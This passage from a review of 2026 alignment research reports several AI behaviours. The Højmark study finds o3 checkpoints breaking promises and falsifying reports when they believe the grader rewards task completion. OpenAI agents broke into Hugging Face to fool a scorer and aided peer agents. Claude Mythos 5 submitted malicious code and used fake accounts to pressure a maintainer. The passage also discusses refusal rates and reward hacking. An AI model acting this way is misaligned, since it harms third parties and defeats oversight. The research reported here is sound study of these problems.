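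The experiment used three style choices in which neither option is better. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it gave the wrong result for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

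Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the o3 run. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others.

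They also applied the method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then took a programming test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish the job. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

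| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In a second test, on falsifying reports, this belief also made a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

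By the end of the run, the model usually kept its word if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. This dependence on its beliefs about the grader is a clearer change than any overall loss of honesty, because the early checkpoint also broke the promise far more than 40% of the time before it was trained on any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' talk of honesty made it more careful.

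This method gets closer to measuring motivation than ordinary tests do. It is like checking whether a mechanic still recommends extra repairs when they earn him nothing. But it can't show whether a model values approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as preventing changes to its own aims. It also depends on how well the model recalls the documents, and recall varied between tasks.

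Højmark and colleagues used the same method on the two models that Redwood had trained to cheat. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The rewards had made both models more inclined to follow the grader. Tests for wider misconduct would miss this kind of change, and Redwood's had found almost nothing in either model.

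Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence that Anthropic found inside Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader even though the model never mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well.

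### Rewarding good conduct

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run with synthetic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A conversation might concern a risky firmware update or how to come off a medication safely. A grader scored each response against criteria for the relevant trait. A baseline model had the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

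The model trained with the new conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were declines on three tests. In another run, all the new conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. One of these tests used programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

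Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Since both models trained on the same conversations, the difference must come from the reward. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can shape dispositions well beyond the situations used in training.

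Capability changed too:

| Test | Baseline | Rewarded for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that good conduct doesn't reduce capability, but a seven-point gain in software engineering is more than the absence of a loss. Perhaps a model that checks its claims and admits uncertainty also makes fewer mistakes in its code, though two training runs can also differ by chance. A change aimed at values came with higher scores for skill, in a stage that developers often use to teach skill.

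Some of the improvement in conduct might come from the model refusing more often. It refused in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The model might also have become better at recognising tests. But it improved on 14 of 16 tests that used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic and other production use, although the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

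A reward-seeking model could also produce many of these results. It would learn from the new conversations that graders like honesty and caution, and then act honestly and cautiously wherever it suspected a grader. Højmark's method would be a good way to test for this, because a model that had come to value honesty should stay honest even after learning that its grader no longer rewards honesty.

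The training also seemed to make good conduct harder to remove. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a model that had not been through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general misalignment test scored from 0 to 1, while the model rewarded for good conduct lost 0.08. This counts against the idea that anything post-training adds must be easy to remove. But the smaller loss may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to rewarding good conduct, since the other model had had neither.

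### What agents did in 2026

Some agents have pursued high scores well outside the tasks they were given. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents an impossible task. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in anyway.

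Reward-seeking seems to explain only part of this behavior. The agents shared information with one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take that risk unless it already expected to fail. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help peers. Such solidarity is common in human writing, so pretraining may have contributed to it.

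In the same month, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute ran the test with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

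Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The model could therefore judge an act to be harmful and still carry it out. A supporter of the thin-layer claim might say that its values failed under pressure. Someone who blames task rewards might say that training had taught it to finish the job and find excuses for it. Or a hacking exercise may have brought out a hacker character from the pretraining text. The incident fits all three explanations because every stage of training had shaped the model by the time anyone observed it.

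To tell them apart, someone would have to change one ingredient of the training and leave the rest alone, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they kept the conversations and changed the reward. The news site The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to investigate how the motives behind serious incidents arose from training and deployment. Training records might help in the Hugging Face case, because Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If those episodes earned rewards, training would have strengthened the habit. But the investigation, which gave three outside researchers a total of six days at OpenAI, did not cover the earlier incidents.
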